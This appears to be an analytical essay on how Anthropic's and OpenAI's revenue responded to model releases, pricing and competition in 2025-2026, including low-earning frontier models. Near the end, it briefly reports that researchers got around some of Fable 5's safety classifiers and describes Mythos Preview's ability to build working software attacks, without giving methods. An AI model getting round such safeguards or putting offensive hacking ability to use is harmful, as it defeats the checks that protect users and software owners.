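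Willison says the November models began to affect revenue in April 2026. That date fits the new prices and large companies' alarm at their bills, but the growth began earlier. Uber's chief technology officer said the company had used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months, mostly on Claude Code. Willison points out that Uber had set that budget in 2025, before the agent became so useful. Uber's chief operating officer added that it was hard to connect the heavy use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers. So some of Anthropic's revenue may have come from companies that did not yet know whether the spending paid off.

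### OpenAI's customers and Codex

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew faster than its earlier trend in early 2026, which suggests that Anthropic was not simply taking customers from OpenAI. You and Bye estimate that the combined run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $55 billion at the end of March, an increase of 83% in a quarter, compared with an average of 47% a quarter in 2025. You and Bye caution against reading too much into exact growth rates within the year, because the dates and amounts are uncertain, but the difference is large.

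Customers switching from OpenAI can account for part of Anthropic's gain. Based on these figures, OpenAI's run rate rose from about $21 billion to $25 billion during the quarter. If it had kept growing at its earlier rate of 3.4 times a year, it would have reached about $29 billion. Even if Anthropic had captured all of that $4 billion shortfall, it would be about a fifth of the $21 billion Anthropic gained.

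Anthropic could also have taken business from Google and others, but its existing market share limited how much it could gain this way. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 decision-makers at American companies in November 2025 and estimated that Anthropic received 40% of the companies' spending on language models, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A company with 40% of a fixed market can grow to at most two and a half times its size, but Anthropic's run rate grew more than fivefold by May. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and the survey left out consumers, but even a starting share of 20% would have ruled out growth that large from switching alone.

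If coding agents in general had crossed a threshold, OpenAI's Codex should have sold better too. Some evidence suggests that it improved at about the same time. Willison considers OpenAI's November model equally part of the change, and by late April Codex had rapidly closed the gap with Claude Code, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*. OpenAI's decision to charge by the token also suggests that people were using Codex heavily enough to make flat fees a problem.

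But OpenAI's total revenue did not jump similarly in the first quarter. It grew by less than a fifth, more slowly than before, and Axios cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and users. Codex sales could have multiplied from a small base without changing the total much. OpenAI relied more on ChatGPT subscriptions, and until April a subscriber who did more work with Codex often paid no more for it. Anthropic had more customers who paid by use, and programmers already favoured Claude for coding.

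The result is consistent with a general improvement in coding agents that raised revenue mainly at the company best placed to charge for it. It supports the threshold explanation less strongly than two simultaneous revenue surges would have. Separate sales figures for Codex from those months would test that explanation better.

### A year-end target reached in April

Anthropic's revenue rose faster than the company expected. Its target for the end of 2026 was a run rate of $30 billion, which it reached eight months early, according to Axios. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic had projected at most fourfold growth for the year, which would have meant no more than $36 billion in December. It passed that level by May. Even in the second quarter, Anthropic booked 6% more than its forecast of $10.9 billion, which was reported when the quarter was two thirds over (Fortune, 2026).

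Companies often give investors cautious targets, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic in public. In an interview published in December 2025 and quoted by Fortune (2026), he said it was perhaps most likely that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. According to Epoch AI, the two companies' internal forecasts implied that this would happen in 2026 or 2027.

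How far revenue exceeded Anthropic's target still helps to separate the explanations. Anthropic controlled its billing terms and product launches, and it had tested Opus 4.5 before anyone could buy it. If it set the target around the end of 2025, it could have allowed for the new Enterprise plan and Cowork, but it could not know how much work customers would give the agents. OpenAI made a similar mistake in 2022 when it forecast its revenue for the following year. Both developers knew what their models could do but badly underestimated how much people would pay to use them.

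## Competing releases by OpenAI and Anthropic, July to November 2026

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the summer of 2026. Nolan reports that its revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, after rising 144% in the second. OpenAI's growth sped up that summer, after it released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but stopped in the autumn.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 points on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 5-point gain equalled about four months of progress.

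### Releases and run rates

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic ($ billion) | OpenAI ($ billion) | Main releases since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May | 47 | no figure | |
| End of July | 65 | no figure | Claude Fable 5 (June), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July) |
| Mid-August | no figure | 40 | |
| 30 September | 71 | 50 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 31 October | 81 | no figure | |
| End of November | no figure | 50 | Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November), GPT-6.2 |

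The July and August figures come from Axios, and the October figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). For November, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report. 钛媒体's *GPT-5.6开放，跑分之外的隐忧* (2026), a Chinese account of Sol's launch, says Fable 5 was released about a month before Sol. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 is from September. GPT-6 Astra's release date is less clear, but Mowshowitz counts the model among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter, so it presumably came out before October.

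Anthropic's figure for 30 September is consistent with its accounts. A run rate of $65 billion in July means revenue of about $5.4 billion that month, leaving $11.6 billion of the quarter's revenue for August and September. Growth of 4.5% a month would produce that amount and bring the run rate to $71 billion in September.

Growth was therefore very uneven. Anthropic's run rate rose by about 17% a month in June and July, 4.5% a month in August and September, and 14% in October. The weak late summer is hard to see in the third-quarter total because sales on 1 July were already well above their second-quarter average. If sales had stopped growing that day, Anthropic would still have booked about $15 billion in the third quarter. More than half of the 47% increase came from growth before July.

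Fable 5 did not visibly speed up Anthropic's revenue growth. Monthly growth was at least 31% in April and May, then fell in the two months when the model came out. But this is a poor test of demand for the model, because the US government took it off the market for a time in June. Revenue after the release of Opus 5.5 is more consistent with a short lag. By the end of October, the first full month after that release, Anthropic's revenue was about $7 billion above its trend since July. Fable 5.2 came out after the last published revenue figure.

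### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI first offered Sol in late June as a preview for about 20 partners that the US government had approved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol under government access*, OpenAI was openly frustrated with this arrangement, which delayed general sales by about two weeks.

Sol was less capable than Fable 5, which scored 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, compared with Sol's 64.6%. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), some early testers said Fable had greater raw intelligence, but Sol had a reputation as the more reliable model for regular tasks. The Decoder found that Sol nearly matched Fable 5 on combined benchmarks at a third of the cost.

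OpenAI's revenue began growing faster within weeks. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that the revenue run rate rose by more than 20% in July and the enterprise run rate by 32%, according to 新浪网's *ARR或飙至400亿美元，OpenAI营收翻倍，企业业务成为增长核心引擎* (2026). Revenue had grown by 18% over the whole second quarter.

According to Quartz (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told staff on 29 July that annualized revenue in July had already exceeded the total for the second quarter. Almost any company's annualized revenue exceeds its quarterly revenue, because a year is four times as long, so Friar probably meant that July had added more to the run rate than the whole second quarter had. The other figures fit this reading. The run rate was about $25 billion at the end of March and, judging by second-quarter revenue, near $28 billion at the end of June, an increase of about $3 billion. A 20% rise in July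 would have added more than $5 billion.

CNBC reported in August that OpenAI's revenue was up 35% on the previous quarter since Sol's release, and its enterprise revenue was up more than 50%, according to a summary by TechFeed. Those figures covered only part of the quarter. Revenue for the full quarter was $10 billion, up from about $6.7 billion, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

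Most of the increase came from businesses. Friar said that enterprise revenue had doubled and now made up half of the total, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍*. If both statements refer to quarterly revenue, enterprise sales rose from $2.5 billion to $5 billion, while consumer sales rose 19%, from $4.2 billion to $5 billion. Enterprise sales probably grew faster partly because businesses are billed by usage, while most consumers pay a flat fee.

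OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for companies, on the same day as Sol, and cut prices later in July. Friar credited the growth to Sol, ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex, and in November she also named cybersecurity tools and OpenAI's Dots agents. Astra and Dots can't explain the growth in July, but they may account for part of the rise from $40 billion in mid-August to $50 billion at the end of September. The evidence supports a lag of less than a month for the July releases together, but it doesn't show how much Sol would have earned by itself.

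### Revenue moved and revenue added

Some of OpenAI's gain came from customers switching from Anthropic. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, told staff in July that people who "went deep on Claude Code" had run up very high bills and looked for an alternative. Adding the two companies' quarterly revenue together removes the effect of this switching.

| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
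|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Both | 10.4 | 18.3 | 27.0 |
| Growth of both | | 76% | 48% |

Combined growth slowed much less than Anthropic's own, and at 48% it was almost exactly the quarterly average for 2025. OpenAI had been losing share to Anthropic, but Anthropic's share of the combined total was 63% in both the second and third quarters.

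Any estimate of how much customers switching to OpenAI contributed to Anthropic's slowdown depends on the growth one expected. If Anthropic had grown by 144% again, it would have booked $28.3 billion, $11.3 billion more than it did. If OpenAI had grown by 18% again, it would have booked $7.9 billion, $2.1 billion less than it did. Even if all of that $2.1 billion came from Anthropic's customers, it would be less than a fifth of Anthropic's shortfall.

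But growth of 144% a quarter amounts to 35-fold growth a year, which nobody should have expected to last. Measured against Epoch AI's earlier trend of sevenfold growth a year, Anthropic's revenue fell short by only $1.9 billion, and OpenAI's additional revenue was large enough to account for all of that. Customers switching to OpenAI could explain why Anthropic fell below that trend, but not why the spring surge ended.

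Spending data suggest that many customers bought more from both companies. TechFeed reports that Ramp, which tracks business spending, found that companies' API spending in the third quarter was up 82% for OpenAI and 76% for Anthropic. The figures cover only part of the quarter, and Ramp's customers may not be typical, since Anthropic's total revenue rose much less. Still, large-scale switching between the two would have left at least one with weak growth.

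The sum combines revenues that the companies calculate differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If counting partner sales at full price added 40% to OpenAI's revenue in both quarters, the combined growth would still be 48%, but customers who switched between the companies through a cloud service could distort that figure. The sum also leaves out Google and the makers of cheap open models, so a customer who left Claude for one of those would look like lost demand.

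### How a better model can lower revenue

What a developer earns from usage is the product of three quantities:

revenue = tasks × tokens per task × price per token

A new model can use fewer tokens per task by solving a problem in fewer steps, and developers often cut the price per token when they release one. Revenue then falls unless customers give the model enough additional work.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol at $30 per million output tokens, and Sam Altman said it used up to 54% fewer output tokens on agentic coding than models of similar performance. Suppose a rival model at the same price needs 100,000 output tokens for a task, which would cost $3. If Sol used 54% fewer, the task would cost $1.38. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, later listed Sol at half the launch price in *GPT-5.6 Sol*. At that price, the task would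 cost 69 cents, and a customer who switched from the rival would have to run more than four times as many such tasks to spend as much as before.

In its filing, quoted by Nolan, Anthropic attributes "a decrease of approximately $600 million" between the second and third quarters to contractual discounts and to price cuts that came with new model versions. If the same usage had brought in another $600 million, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Those five percentage points are a small part of the fall in growth from 144%, and they overstate the loss from lower prices, because some customers used the models more once they were cheaper.

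The $600 million also excludes savings from shorter answers, which reduce the number of tokens sold rather than their price. If a new model does the same task for 40% less in total, customers must run two thirds more tasks for the developer to earn as much as before. In such cases, revenue grows more slowly than the amount of work the models do.

Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook told Axios that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 could cost less per completed task than rivals with lower prices per token, because it got the answer right more often and customers spent less on repeats and checking. The investor Gavin Baker said Anthropic had used tokens much more efficiently than OpenAI, but OpenAI had closed some of the gap. Anthropic's higher prices would have become harder to justify as that advantage shrank.

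### Why Anthropic's growth slowed

Mowshowitz favours the explanation that Anthropic's models appealed less to users than OpenAI's, and the revenue record partly supports it. OpenAI's growth sped up as Anthropic's slowed, and Anthropic's recovered after Opus 5.5. But Opus 4.7, one of the models that users disliked, came out in April, and Anthropic's run rate then rose by more than half in less than two months. An unpopular model did little harm until customers had a good alternative in Sol.

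Fable 5 might have made up for the weaker Opus models, but its data-retention terms kept some customers away. According to Forkast, Anthropic worked with more than 100 institutions, including Goldman Sachs and Visa, to develop safeguards that offer zero data retention or customer-controlled storage. If the retention terms held regulated companies back, part of Fable's lag came from contracts rather than doubts about the model.

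Price resistance began before OpenAI's summer releases. In early June, one of Anthropic's early investors told Axios that companies were realizing how much they spent on Claude (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Matt Rogers, who runs the start-up Mill, called the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential". The second-quarter accounts suggest that Anthropic's monthly growth had already fallen to about 18% in June, so cost may have slowed sales before Sol offered a cheaper substitute. The direct effect of lower prices was modest, but the $600 million excludes lost and postponed work.

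Seasonality is the weakest of these explanations. If companies used much less AI in summer, OpenAI's growth should have slowed too, but its enterprise revenue doubled. Anthropic also had no summer slump in 2025, when its run rate grew faster between July and October than in the last months of the year. Holidays may have slowed growth in August and made October look stronger, but one earlier year is too little to measure the effect.

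Saturation among programmers would mean that most of those who wanted a coding agent already had one. You and Bye's threshold explanation predicts that this will eventually slow growth. OpenAI's results suggest that saturation was not the main cause, because Friar named coding first among the sources of enterprise growth. OpenAI could have taken that business from Anthropic in a saturated market, but the two companies' combined revenue rose by $8.7 billion in the quarter, which would be hard to explain if the market had stopped growing.

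Anthropic's largest customers were closer to saturation. According to Sacra, the top five brought in about 25% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026 but only 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. If their share was the same in the first and second quarters, their spending rose by only about 6% in the third, while everyone else's rose by more than 60%. A different split between the first two quarters would change these rates, but the top five's spending would still have grown much more slowly.

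The names of the five are not public. Anthropic's biggest customers in 2025 were probably makers of coding tools, and such companies have been moving work to their own models and to cheaper ones. The slowdown among the largest customers could therefore have happened because a few buyers were trying to save money rather than because programmers were losing interest. Deutscher (2026) also reports, in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, that Anthropic had to buy computing capacity at a premium because it needed more than it had expected. Some of that capacity may have been for training, but Anthropic would be unlikely to have run short if its customers had lost interest.

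Stronger competition from OpenAI and customers' resistance to high bills together best explain the slowdown. The two reinforced each other, because customers who thought Claude was too expensive could do little until a rival was good enough to switch to.

### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations. The Journal's sources largely blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Forlini reports that one early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Opus 5.5 for coding, though he praised how well it operated a computer. OpenAI's sales fell short even though GPT-6.2 Astra had a record-level score on Epoch AI's index, roughly tying Fable 5.2.

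GPT-6.2 probably arrived too late to explain the whole plateau. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November still listed GPT-6 Astra as the previous record holder, and the result for GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. If OpenAI released the model around then, its reception can't have held down sales in October. Google's well-received Neon model came out in the second half of November, also too late to affect October sales.

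*OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites insiders who say customers did not increase their spending. Both consumers and companies spent less in October and November than OpenAI had expected, according to *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic's $10 billion gain in October makes it plausible that companies switched from OpenAI, especially after Opus 5.5. Switching is less likely to explain the weak spending by consumers, who make up far less of Anthropic's business.

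Rounding could also hide some growth. A run rate that rose from $48 billion to $52 billion, or by about 4% a month, would be "roughly $50 billion" at both dates. Even 4% would be far below July's rate of more than 20%. If OpenAI was at $50 billion at the end of October, the two companies' combined run rate grew by about 8% that month, from $121 billion to $131 billion, and Anthropic accounted for nearly all of the increase. Between January and August the combined rate had grown by about 18% a month.

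## Frontier releases that earned little

OpenAI's sales were flat in November 2026 even though GPT-6.2 had a record-level score. Earlier strong models had also sold poorly, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepSeek's R1. An estimate based only on ChatGPT, Claude Opus 4.5 and similar successes would overstate how reliably a better model raises revenue. The table lists four more releases that brought in little money, at least at first.

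| Model | Release | Reported gains | Price | Main limit on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | February 2024 | Academic benchmarks | $19.99 a month | Few ways to buy it, quick replacement |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Factual knowledge, writing, conversation | $75 per million input tokens, $150 output | Price |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Images, very long inputs | Free to download | Meta gave it away |
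| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Programming, finding software flaws | $25 per million input tokens, $125 output | Anthropic kept it off general sale |

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview on 27 February 2025. It had used more data and computing power in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, rather than training GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), this produced the company's "largest and best model for chat yet", with broader knowledge and fewer invented answers. GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of question.

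The gains were less useful for technical work, because OpenAI already sold a small reasoning model, o3-mini, that was better at most of it.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

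The programming scores are OpenAI's best internal results, which is why o3-mini's score on software faults is higher than the 49% reported at its release. GPT-4.5 scored highest on the freelance jobs, so it was not worse at every kind of programming.

GPT-4.5 was also much more expensive than GPT-4o. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, compared its API price of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens therefore cost 30 cents instead of 1.5 cents. A developer who switched paid twenty times as much for answers that testers preferred about six times in ten. Someone who needed one good paragraph might not have minded, but an app with a million such requests a day would have paid $300,000 a day instead of $15,000. o3-mini would have cost about 3 cents for the same request,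 even if it had used another 5,000 tokens to reason.

OpenAI said at launch that GPT-4.5 was not a replacement for GPT-4o, and that it might not keep the model in the API because it also needed computing power to build future models. It asked developers whether GPT-4.5 offered them something unique. On 14 April, 46 days after the release, OpenAI told them that it would remove the model on 14 July and recommended GPT-4.1 instead, according to a thread on its developer forum, *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens. GitHub planned to remove GPT-4.5 from its Copilot coding tool a week before the API shutdown, according to its *Upcoming deprecation of o1, GPT-4.5, o3-mini, and GPT-4o* (2025).

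OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's sales, so the model's withdrawal is the main, though indirect, evidence that they were low. When chips are scarce, a company may drop a profitable model because it expects to gain more by using the chips for something else. The withdrawal therefore suggests that GPT-4.5 earned too little for the computing power it used, but doesn't show that few people wanted it.

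Some developers wanted GPT-4.5. One wrote in the forum thread that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o in their own tests but was still far behind GPT-4.5. Another was sad to see GPT-4.5 go but had hesitated to keep using it because of the cost. VentureBeat quotes a user who considered it OpenAI's best non-reasoning model on every benchmark. These are a few vocal users, but their comments are consistent with people liking the model but being unable to afford heavy use.

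Existing ChatGPT subscribers paid nothing extra for GPT-4.5, whatever its API price. Those on the $200 Pro plan could use it on the day of its release, and OpenAI planned to start adding Plus subscribers the following week. Any effect on sign-ups or upgrades is hard to isolate because OpenAI released its image generator less than four weeks later.

### Gemini Ultra and Llama 4

Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and reported that it beat the best published results on 30 of 32 benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Google reported scores of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra and 86.4% for GPT-4. This lead depended on the testing method, as GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% when each model gave a single answer after five worked examples.

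Google first offered Ultra to the public on 8 February 2024, as part of a $19.99 monthly subscription that also included two terabytes of online storage. Most developers could not buy it through an API. A week after the release, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it said performed about as well as Ultra with less computing power.

Google did not report Ultra's sales separately, and some subscribers may have paid mainly for the storage. The claim that few people paid for Ultra is therefore an inference from the limited access and the quick arrival of a more efficient model. OpenAI's run rate rose from about $2 billion to $3.4 billion in the first half of 2024, so Ultra evidently did not draw away enough ChatGPT customers to stop OpenAI's growth.

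Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 in two versions, Scout and Maverick. Almost anyone could download them for free, though the largest companies needed Meta's permission. Meta reported that Maverick beat GPT-4o on a range of tests and estimated that Maverick cost 19 to 49 cents per million tokens to run. A version of Maverick came second on LMArena, a site where people choose between unlabelled answers from two models. But Meta had tuned that version for conversation and released a different one, which ranked far lower.

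Meta gave up most of the direct revenue from Llama 4 by letting other companies run the model and charge for it. DeepSeek had done the same with R1, but R1 was close to the frontier, while the released Llama 4 was weaker than its early ranking suggested. Llama 4's small revenue is therefore poor evidence of how customers respond to a large jump in capability.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a much clearer jump. *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, published in April 2026 in the investor's newsletter UncoverAlpha, listed its score on SWE-bench Verified as 93.9%, compared with about 81% for Claude Opus 4.6. In another test, which involved turning a weakness in the Firefox browser into a working attack, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in several hundred attempts, while Opus 4.6 almost never did.

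The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found unusually fast progress. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It later reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both gone well beyond that trend.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic initially considered models of this class too dangerous to release because they could find security weaknesses. According to an earlier Fortune article (2026), access was by invitation and only for defensive security work.

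The participants included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which describes the programme, lists prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times those of Opus 4.6. But Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free usage. According to Tech Brew, Anthropic later loosened the programme's confidentiality terms so that participants could share their findings with other companies and the public.

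Even if participants had paid for all of this usage, it would have added little to Anthropic's revenue. Spending $100 million over nine weeks, the time until Anthropic put a similar model on general sale, would add about $0.6 billion to the annual run rate. That is 2% of the $30 billion Anthropic had announced the day before it unveiled the model. The actual revenue was probably much lower because the first $100 million was free, but Anthropic did not publish what participants paid beyond that.

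Anthropic was short of chips when it restricted Mythos Preview. UncoverAlpha suspected that the company had too few to serve the model widely, and that this was a second reason for the restrictions. A leaked draft of the announcement described the model as very expensive to run. Claude users were already reaching their usage limits sooner, and the service had five major outages in March. The shortage may have made it easier for Anthropic to forgo the sales, but it doesn't explain the restrictions very well. A company short of chips can charge a high price or limit each customer's use, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and o1-preview, without confining customers to defensive security work.

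### When the public could buy something comparable

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Mythos Preview. A week later, Willison (2026) noted AISI's finding that it was comparable to Mythos at detecting security vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, although The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the network had no active defences. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, added that a smaller, cheaper model could do as well with more guidance from its user.

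OpenAI's revenue grew by only 18% in the quarter when it released GPT-5.5, even though it doubled its API price. This suggests that few customers would pay much more for better hacking ability. That quarter's growth is a weak guide to what Mythos Preview would have earned, because Mythos Preview's lead in ordinary programming was larger and lasted longer. It scored 77.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, according to UncoverAlpha, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6% three months later.

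Customers who wanted that programming ability had to wait for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. It cost 60% less than Mythos Preview, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. To make the model safe enough for general sale, Anthropic added separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. These included most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Requests were passed on in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most users had almost the full ability of the restricted version, Mythos 5. Business customers had to let Anthropic keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days.

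Sales lasted three days. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same software flaws. It trained a new safeguard, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, twelve weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

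Companies other than Anthropic may also have gained from Mythos Preview. The chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, a security company in the programme, said Mythos had boosted demand, according to Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks Q3 strong as CEO says Mythos boosted demand*. The company forecast quarterly revenue 32% higher than a year earlier. But it was also integrating a business it had merged with, so only part of that growth could have come from worries about AI hacking.

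Both developers continued to restrict some models. Anthropic extended its programme to about 150 more organisations but, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, still limits that model to vetted security specialists and life scientists, at prices from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI added GPT-5.6 Cyber and two levels of access for approved defenders in August, according to its *Changelog*, and released GPT-6 Cyber in November. These restrictions cost much less revenue than keeping Mythos Preview off sale, because other customers could buy Fable or an ordinary GPT model for most of the same work.

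### Low demand or limited supply

Of these releases, only GPT-4.5 was a clear test of demand, because developers could buy it from the first day, OpenAI could offer it in ChatGPT, and it was clearly better than GPT-4o. Its price probably limited its revenue, since it cost far more than the improvement was worth for most uses. Cheaper models made this problem worse, as o3-mini was already available and GPT-4.1 came out within seven weeks.

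GPT-4.5's clearest gains were in factual knowledge, conversation and writing, while much of the fast-growing spending on AI in early 2025 was for coding. A large price cut would have shown whether price or usefulness mattered more, but OpenAI never made one, and the model's running costs may have ruled it out. The developers' comments suggest that some would have used GPT-4.5 much more at a lower price, but programmers would still have had good reason to choose a reasoning model.

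The revenue from the other releases depended more on what their developers chose to sell. Google offered Ultra in a subscription but gave most developers no way to build on it. GPT-3 had an API but no product for the public. Meta gave Llama 4 away, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Low revenue in such cases does not show that customers were slow to see the value of a better model.

### Payment through a successor

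A model that earns little can still help its developer build one that earns a lot. OpenAI made this argument when it released GPT-4.5, predicting that models like it would become a stronger foundation for reasoning and for agents that use other software. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* took this as a hint that OpenAI might turn it into a reasoning model. If later models did depend on GPT-4.5, it produced revenue later, through those models.

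The argument is plausible, since developers reuse methods and can train a small model on a large one's answers. But developers learn something from almost every model, so the same reasoning could be used to call any failure a delayed success. Crediting GPT-4.5 with later revenue would require knowing which models OpenAI built with its help and how much worse they would have been without it. OpenAI has not published enough to work this out.

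One user's complaint in the same forum thread gives some reason for doubt. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, the user wrote that it could not replace GPT-4.5 for writing. If others shared that view, OpenAI's revenue kept growing even though GPT-5 did not fully reproduce the ability that had distinguished GPT-4.5. However, GPT-4.5 could still have contributed to GPT-5's other abilities.

Mythos Preview has a much clearer successor, Fable 5, which offered similar abilities to the public nine weeks later. Even so, Anthropic's revenue growth slowed that summer instead of surging again. The suspension in June and the data-retention terms that Mowshowitz mentions probably held back Fable 5's sales. Growth might have slowed even more without the model.

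### How much these cases correct the bias

Releases that earned little matter more for estimating how often revenue responds to a new model than for estimating how fast it responds. If three of ten new models raise revenue after two months and the other seven have no visible effect, a study of the three successes would correctly find a two-month lag. But anyone who used that lag to predict higher revenue two months after every release would be wrong about seven of the ten.

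How long a model was on sale also limits what it can show about customers' lag. GPT-4.5 was in the API for about four and a half months, so it shows only that any large response would have taken longer than that. Mythos Preview was never on general sale, so it can't be used to measure how quickly customers respond. The lag for its level of capability starts with the release of Fable 5, or of GPT-5.5 if the capability in question is hacking. Treating Mythos Preview as a commercial failure would make customers look slower than they were.

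A fair sample would select models by a rule that ignores revenue, such as including every model that set a new record on a capability index, and follow each for the same period, perhaps six months from general sale. The available data make this difficult. Epoch AI has no formal criteria for choosing the companies in its database. It gives priority to those near the frontier or with the greatest commercial importance, and it has left out some, such as Alibaba, because they publish too little. For revenue, it has concentrated on companies whose main business is AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so poor sales of a Google or Meta model are especially hard to find.

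Even for OpenAI and Anthropic, most revenue figures cover the whole company, so growth in older products can hide a model that sells badly, as it did with GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Developers also have more reason to announce strong sales than weak ones. GPT-4.5 is a known case because OpenAI withdrew it publicly, but a model that stayed on sale and attracted few buyers would leave much less evidence. The known failures show that a higher benchmark score does not always raise revenue, but they are too few, and not chosen systematically enough, to show how often this happens.

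## How fast developers move to a new model

Company revenue can hide how well a single model sells, but records of API use often list each model separately. In these records, programmers start using a good new model within days of its release, and use levels off a few weeks later. Much of this use comes from programmers switching from an older model by the same company, so a new model can become dominant without adding much revenue.

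### One line of code and the work around it

A program sends requests to a language model through an API, and each request includes the model's name. To try a newer model from the same company, a programmer often has to change only that name. Moving to another company's model usually also requires a new account and a different request format. OpenRouter, the leading routing platform, removes most of this work by using one request format for hundreds of models. It charges a 5.5% fee on prepaid credit, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025).

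Checking whether the product still works takes longer. Suppose a company uses a model to sort customer complaints, and the old model gets 95% of them right. If a new model gets 97% right, a test on 200 complaints would show about 194 correct answers instead of 190, a difference that chance could easily produce. Reliably detecting a gain that small can take more than a thousand complaints, and someone has to work out the right answer to each.

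Developers also tune their prompts, the written instructions in each request, to how one model behaves. An instruction that kept the old model's answers from running too long may make the new model's answers too short. If the new model formats its answers differently, the software that reads them may fail. Agents are especially sensitive to format changes because they pass the model's output straight to other programs, where one badly formed command can stop the task.

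Data rules can keep developers from switching models even when the switch is technically trivial. Anthropic stored business customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to detect misuse spread over many sessions. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that this overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic kept no data. Anthropic said the rule also covered customers who bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, while the terms for other models stayed the same.

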